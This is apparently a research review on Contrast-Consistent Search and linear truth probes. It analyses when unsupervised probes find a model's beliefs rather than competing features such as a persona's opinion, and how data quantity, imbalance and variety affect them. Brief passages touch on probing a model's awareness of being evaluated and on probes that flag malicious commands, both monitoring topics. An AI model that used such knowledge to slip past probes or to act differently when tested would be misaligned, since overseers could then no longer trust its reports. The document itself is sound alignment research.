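Farquhar and colleagues expect many features in a model to behave like truth, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. They therefore disagree with a hope they attribute to Burns, that there are only a few such features, so people could list them and pick out the right one.

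The length of the list matters less than how often the wrong candidates agree with the truth. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and each wrong one agrees with the truth on a random half of all questions. Ten labelled questions would eliminate all but about one of the wrong candidates. But a wrong candidate that agrees with the truth on 95% of questions would have a 60% chance of passing the same test (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Millions of unlabelled questions would not lower that chance unless they helped people choose which questions to label.

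### A stronger impossibility result

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to an earlier one about images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn a "disentangled" representation of arbitrary data without labels. A disentangled representation of a picture has a separate number for each factor the picture depends on, such as the position of an object or the lighting.

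The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new factors:

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

y₁ and y₂ are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Any process that makes pictures from z₁ and z₂ can be rewritten as one that makes the same pictures, equally often, from y₁ and y₂. But changing z₁ changes both y₁ and y₂, so a representation that separates one pair of factors must mix up the other. The pictures contain no information about which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors and to distributions that, unlike this one, change shape under rotation.

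Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data, which would let simple supervised methods reach the best possible accuracy. They add that real data may have structure that favours the right factors, so a method with suitable built-in preferences (inductive biases) could still succeed. To test existing preferences, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in scores, and a lucky run with bad settings could easily beat an unlucky run with good ones. They found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

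The image result is stronger in one respect, since it rules out every method that uses only unlabelled pictures, while the theorems about CCS cover a single loss function. Truth and Alice's opinion may give the same CCS loss but differ in other measurable ways, such as how much they vary or in which layer they appear. A different method could use such a difference, but its designers would need a reason to expect truth to differ in a particular direction, for example by varying more than Alice's opinion.

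Linear methods also have an advantage here because, as Locatello and colleagues note, independent factors can be recovered if they combine linearly and don't have normal distributions. With enough data, a linear method might therefore find separate directions for truth and Alice's opinion, but it would not show which direction was which.

### How many pairs a linear probe can memorise

How much data it takes to reduce sampling error depends on how many weights the probe has. A linear probe has one weight for each of the d numbers in a vector, and n contrast pairs give it 2n vectors. If d is at least 2n and no vector is a combination of the others, the equations

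θ · uᵢ = sᵢ and θ · vᵢ = tᵢ

have a solution for any target values. Someone could answer the training questions by tossing a coin and set the targets to 10 and −10 wherever the coin says "Yes", and to −10 and 10 wherever it says "No". The resulting probe reproduces every coin toss with a loss of about 0.000000002 per pair.

Subtracting the averages hardly reduces this freedom. The targets for the "Yes" texts must then add up to zero, as must those for the "No" texts, but this rules out only the two labellings that give every question the same answer. With any other labelling, the targets can still add up to zero if they are larger in magnitude on the side with fewer questions.

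Burns and colleagues' standard training set has 600 questions, each giving a pair of vectors per wording, or 1,200 vectors in all. A probe with a width of 4,096 has more than three times as many weights as it needs to memorise any labelling. A probe with a width of 1,024 has too few to reach every target exactly, but it only has to place each vector on the correct side of a boundary. A classical counting argument shows that if the vectors are independent random noise, a linear probe can almost always do this until there are nearly twice as many vectors as weights. With 1,024 weights, it would nearly always succeed for 900 pairs and almost never for 1,150.

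The two texts in a real pair share a question, so their vectors resemble each other. The probe must use about one weight per pair to cancel what the two vectors share, which lowers the limit. If the vectors are almost identical, the limit is about two pairs for every three weights, or 683 pairs at width 1,024 and 2,731 at width 4,096. By this estimate, 600 pairs are too few to rule out memorisation at either width.

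This describes what a probe could do, but a trained probe may not do it. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so separating an arbitrary labelling may require very large weights that 1,000 steps of training never reach. Experiments are needed to measure how much CCS probes overfit in practice.

Well past the limit, every probe's training loss is close to its loss on new pairs from the same source. A probe can then have a low loss only if it tracks something the model represents, whether that is truth or Alice's opinion.

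The pairs must also be independent. If nine wordings of a question give nearly the same vectors after the averages are removed, a probe that memorises one has more or less memorised them all. The 5,400 pairs made from nine wordings of 600 questions may therefore be too few for a probe with 4,096 weights, even though the number seems large enough.

### Which feature wins in a large sample

The principal component method doesn't memorise labels, but chance affects it in a different way. Suppose that each difference vector is

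d = a·t + c·e + noise

Here t is the truth direction, and a is positive if the correct answer is "Yes" and negative if it is "No". The direction e, perpendicular to t, belongs to a competing feature with strength c, and the noise has the same variance in every direction. In the example below, a and c are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 5. These values are illustrative and do not come from any language model.

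At an angle α from the truth direction, the variance is

4 cos²α + 5 sin²α + noise = 4 + sin²α + noise

This is largest at 90 degrees, where the direction is e. With more pairs, the measured variances approach the true ones, so the method converges on the competing feature. That feature is independent of the answers, so the probe is right half the time.

In a small sample, truth may have the larger measured variance by luck. The ratio of two sample variances follows a known distribution, which gives the chances in the table. The last column shows the effect of a and c being slightly correlated by chance in a finite sample, which tilts the selected direction from the leading feature towards the other. The tilt never reaches 45 degrees, so it doesn't change which feature is closer.

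| Pairs | Truth leads if its variance is 4 and the competitor's is 5 | Truth leads if its variance is 5 and the competitor's is 4 | Typical tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 69% | 32° |
| 200 | 6% | 94% | 16° |
| 2,000 | almost never | almost always | 6° |

More data makes the probe more likely to find the feature with the larger variance, which helps if that feature is truth and does equal harm if it is the competitor. Two researchers with separate samples of 20 pairs would find the same leading feature 57% of the time. With 200 pairs each they would agree 89% of the time, and with 2,000 almost always. These figures are the same whichever feature has the larger variance, so agreement between the samples is no evidence that the probe has found truth.

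The closer the two variances are, the more pairs are needed. If they were 4 and 4.2, it would take about 4,100 pairs, rather than 200, to reduce to 6% the chance that the weaker feature comes first. Schouten and Bloem may have found a real case of this competition in a dataset of cause-and-effect questions. The strongest direction their eigenvalue method found tracked whether an answer was pleasant, and truth probably came second.

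The illustration has only two directions, but real activations have thousands, and noise in the additional directions can also mislead the method. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009) notes that a sample's covariance matrix has no more non-zero eigenvalues than there are examples. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, for a total of 4,096. In a sample of 600 pairs, that total is shared among at most 600 eigenvalues, so they average about 6.8. Directions that contain only noise can therefore appear to have almost seven times their true variance, and a real feature has to stand out against them.

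The same paper shows that the leading component of a sample can remain wrong, however large the sample, if the number of dimensions grows along with the number of examples. Its error bound rises with the ratio of dimensions to examples and falls as the signal becomes stronger relative to the noise. *High Dimensional Principal Component Scores and Data Visualization* (2012) reports that the sample components do converge if the number of dimensions becomes negligible compared with the variance of the components of interest. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) restates the classical result that the sample covariance matrix converges to the true one if the number of dimensions is fixed. This last result applies to a probe on a particular language model, because the width of a layer never changes. With enough pairs, the principal component method will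 therefore find the direction of greatest variance, provided that no other direction ties with it.

The CCS loss separates the two features less clearly. Suppose both are perfectly consistent, with the texts in each pair at 2 and −2 along the truth direction and at 2.24 and −2.24 along the competing one. With θ of length 1, the loss is 0.014 for truth and 0.009 for the competitor. Both losses approach zero as θ gets longer, but the competitor's is lower at any given length. More pairs of the same kind would not change these losses. The feature a run finds can therefore depend on its random start as well as on the variances.

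### When most answers are the same

The calculation so far assumes that half of the correct answers are "Yes". *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that nobody can guarantee this without knowing the answers. Its example is asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes the answer is nearly always "No".

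In the earlier example, where nine in ten answers were "Yes", subtracting the averages cut the variance of truth from 1 to 0.36. That is one case of a general formula. Let π be the share of "Yes" texts that are true, and place true texts at 1 along the truth direction and false texts at −1. The average position of the "Yes" texts is

π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1

After the subtraction, the true "Yes" texts lie at 2(1 − π) and the false ones at −2π. The average is now zero, so the variance is

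π · 4(1 − π)² + (1 − π) · 4π² = 4π(1 − π)

The "No" texts have the same variance, 4π(1 − π). This equals 1 when the answers are balanced, so it is also the fraction of its balanced variance that the truth feature keeps. The fraction doesn't depend on the number of examples. If 99% of the answers are "Yes", the truth feature keeps about 4% of its balanced variance whether there are a thousand pairs or a million.

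Imbalance also harms a probe that has found the truth direction. The two groups of questions remain the same distance apart, but the cut-off at zero no longer lies halfway between them. The last column of the table assumes that the positions have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Share of "Yes" answers | Position of "Yes" questions | Position of "No" questions | Truth variance left | Accuracy along the truth direction |
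|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 | 98% |
| 75% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 88% |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 | 69% |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 | 50% |

At 90%, the probe does worse than answering "Yes" to everything. AUROC would not show this, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. AUROC falls only if the imbalance causes training to choose a different direction.

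That can happen at moderate imbalances. In the favourable version of the earlier illustration, truth has a variance of 5 when evenly split, and an evenly split competitor has a variance of 4. Truth has the larger variance as long as 5 × 4π(1 − π) is greater than 4, so π must lie between about 28% and 72%. Outside that range, a larger sample makes the method more certain to choose the competitor. At 99%, truth's variance at an even split would have to be about 25 times the competitor's for the method to choose truth. The formula applies to competing features too, so a lopsided competitor also loses variance, but one that divides the questions evenly, such as Alice's randomly assigned opinion, does not.

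Canavan and colleagues were still subtracting the averages in this way in 2026, and later experiments measure how much imbalance costs in practice.

Some questions allow a partial remedy that needs no labels. In the DBpedia task, Farquhar and colleagues put the two possible topics in random order and made the contrast pair from "choice 1" and "choice 2". Each choice is then correct about half the time, whatever the topics are. The same shuffling would balance a question about whether some code is safe or malicious. But if 99% of the code is safe, the option labelled "safe" would be right 99% of the time. A probe that detects the word "safe" would then give almost the same answers as one that tracks the truth, so shuffling removes the imbalance but introduces a competing feature.

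### When varied data could help

Adding different kinds of data can make truth the feature with the largest variance even when adding more of the same kind cannot, because a competing feature may be absent from some of the new data. If the competitor has a variance of 5 in one dataset and is absent from another of equal size, its variance in the combined data is only 2.5. A truth feature with a variance of 4 in both datasets then has the larger variance. In general, truth has the larger variance in this example if the competitor is present in fewer than 80% of the pairs. The most favourable case is many datasets that each have a different competitor, because combining them dilutes every competitor but not truth. Combining datasets doesn't dilute a competitor that is present in all of them, such as what most people believe.

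Varied data can also help if the link between truth and the competing feature changes between datasets. Suppose Alice is right about 90% of the questions in one dataset. Her opinion and the truth then divide the questions almost the same way, and the principal component method finds a blend of the two. If truth has a fixed strength of 2.24 and her opinion a fixed strength of 2, the selected direction is 41 degrees from truth. Along this direction, the questions Alice gets right are 3.00 from the cut-off, but those she gets wrong are only 0.37 from it, so a little noise is enough to misclassify some of them.

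Suppose we add an equally large dataset in which she is wrong 90% of the time. The correlations cancel out, and the method finds the pure truth direction, with every question 2.24 from the cut-off. If her opinion had the larger variance, the method would find her pure opinion instead. Changing the correlation between her opinion and the truth separates the two features, but it doesn't determine which one the probe uses. A few labels would be enough to determine that if they came from questions she gets wrong.

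Variety could also matter if models represent many XOR combinations of features. If every training question is about geography, a direction for "true" and a direction for "true XOR about geography" divide the examples identically. A probe could learn either one or a mixture, and the XOR direction would give reversed answers on other subjects. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* raises the worry that training data would have to vary in every feature the model represents, which would be impossible to arrange. A participant in the discussion replied that probes generalise better than this would predict, probably because the combined features are less salient.

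All of these benefits require the truth direction to be the same in every dataset. It can differ, since Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain sentences ranked negated ones backwards. If two equally large datasets had perpendicular truth directions, combining them would halve the variance along each, diluting the truth directions in the same way as the directions that compete with them.

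## Experiments that vary the amount and variety of data

More contrast pairs should reduce sampling error and leave identification error unchanged, but experiments are needed to measure how large either error is in a real language model. Burns and colleagues made the first measurements in 2022 by varying the number of pairs and the mix of datasets. CCS often did well with very few pairs, and training it on ten times as many questions barely changed its average accuracy.

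### Six models and ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all from 2022 or earlier. T5, UnifiedQA (a version of T5 trained further to answer questions) and T0 read the question with an encoder and write the answer with a decoder. GPT-J predicts text one token at a time, as chatbots do. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder. The ten datasets cover film and product reviews, the topics of news and encyclopedia articles, whether one text implies or answers another, cause and effect, story endings, reading comprehension and everyday physical tasks.

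Each balanced dataset had 600 training questions, each in about nine wordings, except for COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, which had 300.

The main baseline is zero-shot accuracy, measured by giving the language model the question and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated the outputs by moving the cut-off until half the answers fell on each side. This raised the average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. Calibration, like CCS, benefits from the balanced datasets.

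The table gives accuracies (%), averaged over datasets and wordings.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS, one dataset at a time | CCS, all datasets pooled | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 90.5 |
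| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. CCS was four points more accurate than the calibrated answers on average, though not for RoBERTa or T0, and 12.5 points less accurate than the supervised probes. Those probes were trained on the same 600 questions, so their accuracy isn't an absolute limit and might also rise with more labelled data.

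### From one pair to several hundred

To find out how much data CCS needs, Burns and colleagues trained it on k contrast pairs, with k = 1, 2, 4 and so on. For each model and dataset, they picked one wording, drew k pairs at random, trained a probe on them and tested it on all the dataset's wordings. They repeated this 32 times for each k and averaged the results. More pairs helped, but CCS often did well with very few and sometimes with only one. Results with a single pair varied greatly between datasets. Burns and colleagues conclude that the method's accuracy doesn't depend mainly on having a lot of unlabelled data, and that the direction it looks for may be relatively easy to find.

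The method used slightly more than "a single pair". Burns and colleagues picked the wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and identifying it requires labels. The averages that CCS subtracts must also come from more than one pair, because subtracting a lone pair's own averages would turn both vectors into zeros and leave nothing to train on. So k is the number of pairs in the loss, while other unlabelled texts still contribute through the averages.

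A simple calculation shows how one pair can be enough. Suppose that truth shifts each difference vector by 2 along the truth direction, one way for "Yes" and the other way for "No", and that noise with a variance of 1 affects each of D directions. A probe that points along the difference vector of a single pair then contains a truth component of 2 and noise with a length of about √D. Averaging k difference vectors, after turning them all to face the same way, reduces the length of the noise to about √(D/k). The probe then answers a new question correctly with a probability of about

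Φ(4 / √(4 + D/k))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives the results for two values of D, which are illustrative and don't come from any language model.

| Pairs | Noise in 50 directions | Noise in 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 55% |
| 8 | 89% | 64% |
| 64 | 97% | 82% |
| 600 | 98% | 95% |

The figures for 8 and 64 pairs are optimistic, especially with 1,000 directions, because a method without labels will often turn the wrong vectors when it has few pairs. Still, the calculation suggests why datasets might differ so much. When noise is confined to a few directions, one pair gives a useful probe and a few dozen give nearly all the achievable accuracy. When noise is spread widely, accuracy levels off only after hundreds of pairs. The same table would describe a probe that learns Alice's opinion if "correct" meant agreeing with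 Alice, so learning a feature quickly shows that it is salient but doesn't show that it is truth.

With a single wording, each training set contains at most 600 pairs, so this test can't show what happens with thousands. No later experiment seems to show this either. In their main experiments, Schouten and Bloem kept each training set fixed and varied the random start, while Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct examples instead of the number of examples.

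Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b (2023) from 30 random starts per dataset. Their results show that the random start can cause errors regardless of which examples the probe sees. Every run on Amazon reviews scored about 94%, but runs on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ranged from 49% to 90%. Collecting more pairs would reduce that spread only if it changed which solutions training reaches.

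In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS with its original training settings scored 67% on GSM8K (school maths problems), 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two responses is better. These scores are generous because they use the best layer and the better sign for each benchmark. The paper's own unsupervised method, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the language model can predict from one another, scored 77%, 91% and 68%. CCS therefore missed information that another method obtained without labels. But the comparison used only one version of each benchmark, so it doesn't show whether more pairs would have helped CCS find this information.

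### Pooling datasets and moving between them

Burns and colleagues also trained one probe on all ten datasets combined. The combined data had 5,700 questions, ten times the average for a single dataset, and was much more varied. Mean accuracy rose from 71.2% to 71.5%, which they call insignificant. The gain may be smaller, since the five models' pooled scores in the table average 71.4%.

They estimate that an accuracy averaged over all datasets has a standard error of at most 0.8 points, because it rests on 3,800 separate test questions:

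1 / (2√3800) ≈ 0.008

The standard error of the difference between two such accuracies is then at most about 1.1 points. Only the gains for UnifiedQA (2.7 points) and T0 (7.2 points) are more than twice that size. The losses for RoBERTa (2.0 points) and DeBERTa (1.4 points) could be due to chance. This calculation covers only chance variation in which questions are in the test set, and chance variation in training would add to the error.

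Pooling helps to show how much sampling error matters, because 5,700 questions are well above the earlier estimates of how many a linear probe can memorise. If memorisation were the main reason CCS falls 12.5 points short of the ceiling, pooling should have closed much of the gap, but it closed almost none. But a pooled probe has to use one direction for film reviews, story endings and physics, and that restriction may lower accuracy about as much as the additional questions raise it. Training on 5,700 questions from a single dataset would separate the two effects, but Burns and colleagues didn't include such a test.

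The large gain for T0 seems to have come from the variety of the data. On single datasets, the principal component method scored only 65.3% for this model, compared with a ceiling of 90.5%, so the direction of greatest variance often didn't correspond to truth. If the competing features differed between datasets, pooling would have diluted them while leaving a shared truth direction intact. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation. Variety also did not always make the probes more consistent. For T5, pooling raised accuracy by 1.2 points but doubled the standard deviation between wordings of the same questions, from 3.0 to 6.0 points.

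If the datasets share a truth direction, a probe trained on one should also work on the others. Burns and colleagues tested this for every pair of datasets. Most probes did about as well on a new dataset as probes trained on that dataset, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, 0.6 points higher than probes trained on each dataset separately and slightly higher than probes trained on all ten together. Training on film reviews gave results similar to training on encyclopedia topics.

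They suggest that Amazon reviews work well because the task is easy, so right and wrong answers differ more clearly in the activations. If so, 600 questions that the model finds easy can be as useful as 5,700 mixed ones. The 0.6-point advantage is small enough to be due to chance, especially since Amazon is one of ten possible training sets. The transfer to unseen data was also incomplete, because Burns and colleagues still subtracted the new dataset's own averages. A user could do this without labels, but would need a collection of questions from the new task, and the averages would be reliable only if the answers were roughly balanced.

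### Accurate answers from inconsistent probabilities

Roger repeated parts of this work in 2023 with UnifiedQA and GPT-J, keeping only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. One CCS probe for all of these datasets was nearly as accurate as a separate probe for each. Roger takes this as evidence that CCS finds something the datasets have in common rather than a different shortcut for each. He leaves open whether that feature is what the model believes.

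However, some of Roger's probes had a higher loss on new questions than a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text, which has a loss of 0.20. These probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, with high confidence.

A few such pairs are enough to ruin the average. If a probe gives 0.99 to the "Yes" text and 0.90 to the "No" text, the original loss is

(0.99 − 0.10)² + 0.90² ≈ 0.79 + 0.81 = 1.60

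If one pair in eight looked like this and the rest had a loss of zero, the average loss would already be 0.20. Accuracy could still be high, because in Roger's tests the probe usually scored the correct text higher even when one of its two probabilities was badly wrong.

To illustrate the problem, Roger used UnifiedQA on COPA, the same model and dataset that Burns and colleagues had used to illustrate their method. Their figure showed probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and Burns confirmed that it came from the training questions. On test questions, Roger also found a cluster around 0.5, where the probe's outputs contradicted each other. COPA is the smallest of the datasets, with 300 training questions, and UnifiedQA's vectors contain 1,024 numbers, so a probe has more than enough weights to memorise the training set.

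Roger recommends more data or stronger regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions during training. The original method already used weight decay, a mild form of regularisation that keeps the probe's weights small. When Roger removed it, the test loss became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. This result directly supports the advice about regularisation, but the advice about more data is an inference from the overfitting, since Roger didn't report how the test loss changes as the training set grows.

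Burns called the recommendation useful but disagreed about how much the problem matters. Burns sees CCS as a clustering method for dividing a given set of questions into two groups. Because it needs no labels, anyone who wants answers to very hard questions can include those questions in the training data, which makes the probe's performance on unseen questions less important. Burns also considers accuracy much more important than loss.

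This is a fair defence of CCS as a way to sort a fixed collection of questions, but a weaker defence of treating a low loss as evidence that the answers are right. A probe with enough weights can reach a low loss on the hard questions whatever answers it gives, so adding them to the training data doesn't make those answers more trustworthy. Burns and colleagues also use the training loss to choose among ten random starts, and the loss is less useful for this when every run can fit its pairs almost perfectly.

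### Adding opposite statements

Variety can help most when it breaks a correlation between truth and another feature. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* on three sizes of Llama-2. They trained supervised probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", with or without negated versions such as "The city of Paris is not in France". They also trained probes on "larger than" comparisons of numbers, with or without "smaller than" comparisons. In both cases, adding the opposites improved average accuracy on other datasets.

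Their explanation is that some features correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and it also contains two closely associated names. A probe trained only on plain sentences could learn the association and score well, but "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same names and is false. The probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for plain sentences about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns the highest probability to "France" among countries. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can't rely on association or probability alone.

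Most of the gain from adding negated city sentences came from better results on negated Spanish translations, so the probes may partly have learned how to handle the word "not". The number comparisons are stronger evidence because adding "smaller than" statements improved results on datasets that have little in common with number comparisons. But this addition also doubled the data from 1,980 statements to 3,960, and Marks and Tegmark had no control with 3,960 "larger than" statements. The experiment shows that adding opposites helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from quantity.

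Marks and Tegmark trained CCS only on the combined datasets, because the method needs a statement and its opposite to form a pair, so these experiments did not test whether adding opposites helps CCS. Pairing may already provide some of the benefit that supervised probes got from the added negations. The association between "Paris" and "France" is equally strong in both members of a pair, so it should largely cancel out when CCS compares them.

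The CCS probes carried over well to new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained on fewer than 2,000 pairs of comparisons of numbers between 51 and 99 correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish translations, despite the narrow subject of the training data. Supervised probes trained on the same data did equally well.

More accurate probes weren't always closer to the direction that influences the model. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false translations and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated the false translations like true statements. The table shows the scores for the 13-billion-parameter model.

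| Training data | Supervised probe (logistic regression) | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | – |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | – |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Adding opposites strengthened the effect for cities but almost eliminated it for number comparisons, even though the opposites made the number probes more accurate on the same translations. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between training sets was much smaller, and both CCS probes scored about 0.56.

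### More wordings of the same questions

Rewording questions is the easiest way to produce more training text, and it seems to add the least. Farquhar and colleagues compared training on one wording with training on several, using three datasets and three models: T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. Using one wording was slightly worse in two of the nine combinations, slightly better in two, and made little difference in the other five. They used a single wording in the rest of their experiments. This result would be expected if different wordings of a question give nearly the same vectors.

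The choice of wording can matter more than the number of wordings. Farquhar and colleagues found that accuracy for Chinchilla on TruthfulQA improved when they added an instruction before each question telling the model to interpret it literally and avoid common myths. The questions and answers were the same, so the instruction must have changed how the model represented them. Without labels, a researcher could not have been sure which version worked better. Training on both would not solve this problem, since the probe might follow whichever feature is most salient across the two.

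### The language model's size and training

Changing the language model can affect the results far more than adding data for the probe. The additional training that turned T5 into UnifiedQA raised CCS accuracy from 71.5% to 82.1% and reduced the gap to the supervised ceiling from 13.1 points to 7.7. CCS did poorly on GPT-J. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated why it is weak on models that predict one token at a time and improved its performance on them. Model size also affects whether combining datasets helps. Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter version. Canavan and colleagues also got better results with a larger model when they trained a supervised probe on number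 comparisons and used it to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. But a larger model can also represent competing features more clearly. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, one mention of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead the probes on Chinchilla, while probes on the much smaller instruction-trained T5 were misled only after several repetitions.

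## What the trained probes turn out to contain

Several researchers have examined finished probes, mostly on language models from 2023 and earlier, to learn which feature a probe has found and how much training helped to find it. High accuracy doesn't show either. Many different probes sort the same questions well, and where training gives unstable results, the two statements in a contrast pair often differ in more than truth.

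### Probes with no training

On some of the easier datasets, Roger's random probes averaged 75% accuracy after he chose the better sign for each. Trained CCS probes did better, but they beat random probes by much less than they beat chance.

Burns replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Truth may stand out unusually clearly in UnifiedQA because the model was trained on question answering.

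A simple model shows how clearly. Suppose each difference vector is a truth component of fixed size, pointing one way for "Yes" and the other way for "No", plus noise spread over many directions. Let f be the share of the total variance that comes from truth. A random direction picks up a little truth and a little noise, and both shrink at the same rate as the vectors get wider, so the width cancels out. With balanced answers and the better sign, the average accuracy is

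½ + arcsin(√f)/π

| Share of variance from truth | Average accuracy of a random probe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |

In this model, 75% means that truth accounts for half the variation between paired texts. If the noise lay in only a few directions, a somewhat smaller share would be enough. Either way, almost any method that picks out high-variance directions would succeed on such data, so success there is weak evidence that the CCS loss is good at finding truth.

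Random probes do much worse on at least one other task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's activations show that it is being tested rather than used. Random directions had an average AUROC close to 0.5 in all six models and at every layer. That average is expected even if individual directions are informative, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. But the individual scores were also close to 0.5, so choosing the better sign for each direction would have helped little. The task used single texts instead of contrast pairs, which may account for part of the difference from Roger's result.

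### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger next asked whether CCS finds the only accurate direction. He used recursive CCS, a procedure suggested by Nora Belrose that trains a series of probes, each with a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%.

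Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the direction that represents what the model believes. Choosing one of 20 takes only about 4.3 bits of information, but he found that combinations of these probes often work well too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are about a million (2²⁰) combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits. He took this as evidence against Burns's hope that a few bits would be enough to identify the model's beliefs.

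Burns objected that perpendicular probes can give the same answers. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many different boundaries can separate them. For his purposes, probes that divide the questions the same way are equivalent, whatever the angle between them.

An example with three coordinates shows that this is possible. If every true text is at (1, 1, 1) and every false text is at (−1, −1, −1), a probe that uses only the first coordinate is always right. Setting that coordinate to zero moves the texts to (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1), where a second probe that uses only the second coordinate is also always right. A third probe can use the last coordinate in the same way. The three probes are perpendicular, but they classify every text identically.

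Roger's accuracies don't show whether real probes behave like this. A probe that is 92% accurate and one that is 91% accurate must agree on at least 83% of the questions, even if they never get the same question wrong. They can agree on as many as 99%, if the first probe's mistakes are all among the second's. Probes that agree on only 83% could be tracking different features that both correlate with truth, while probes that agree on 99% are nearly interchangeable. Counting how often the probes agree would have narrowed this down without any labels. But probes that agree on questions that are easy for the model could still disagree on the hard ones, where people would most want to use a probe.

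Supervised probes also leave usable information behind. *Null It Out* (2020) describes a labelled version of the same procedure. It deletes one classifier's direction after another, because a new classifier can often still recover the property after a single deletion. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, measured this in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe trained after the first probe's direction was deleted came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

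If deleting one direction doesn't change a model's answers, the model may still be using another copy of the same information. When Jiang instead deleted directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, while deleting equally many random directions reduced their accuracy by less than 3%. Deleting a single CCS direction is therefore a poor test of whether a language model relies on truth.

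Testing a probe on new questions is more informative than measuring its angle to other probes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) does both with supervised probes on seven datasets. The truth directions for different tasks were largely perpendicular, and the probes often failed on tasks unlike the one they were trained on. Training on a mixture of tasks did not fix these failures. These results are evidence against a truth direction shared by all tasks, which earlier transfer results from Burns and colleagues had seemed to support.

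### One direction that removes everything

Roger also found a single direction whose removal made both CCS and supervised probes fail. He took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements and removed that direction from every vector. New probes then scored about 50%. Finding the direction requires labels showing which statements are true.

This result is compatible with the 20 perpendicular probes, as the three-coordinate example shows. In that example, the difference between the averages points along (1, 1, 1). Deleting that direction moves every text to (0, 0, 0), so no probe can tell them apart, whereas deleting one coordinate at a time takes three steps.

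Most of the 20 probes must also be at a large angle to the difference between the two class averages. Because the probes are perpendicular to one another, the squared cosines of their angles to that difference add up to at most 1. The average squared cosine is therefore at most 0.05, which corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees. Deleting one probe's direction removes, on average, at most 5% of the squared distance between the class averages.

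The collapse to chance follows largely from algebra. If δ is the difference between the class averages, removing the part of each vector that lies along δ reduces that difference to zero, so the two classes end up with the same average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, under the usual convex losses such as the one for logistic regression, a linear classifier can't improve on a constant prediction exactly when the class averages are equal. Under these losses, a linear classifier's expected loss is never lower than it would be if every example sat at the average of its class. If the two averages are equal, the classifier would then make the same prediction for both classes.

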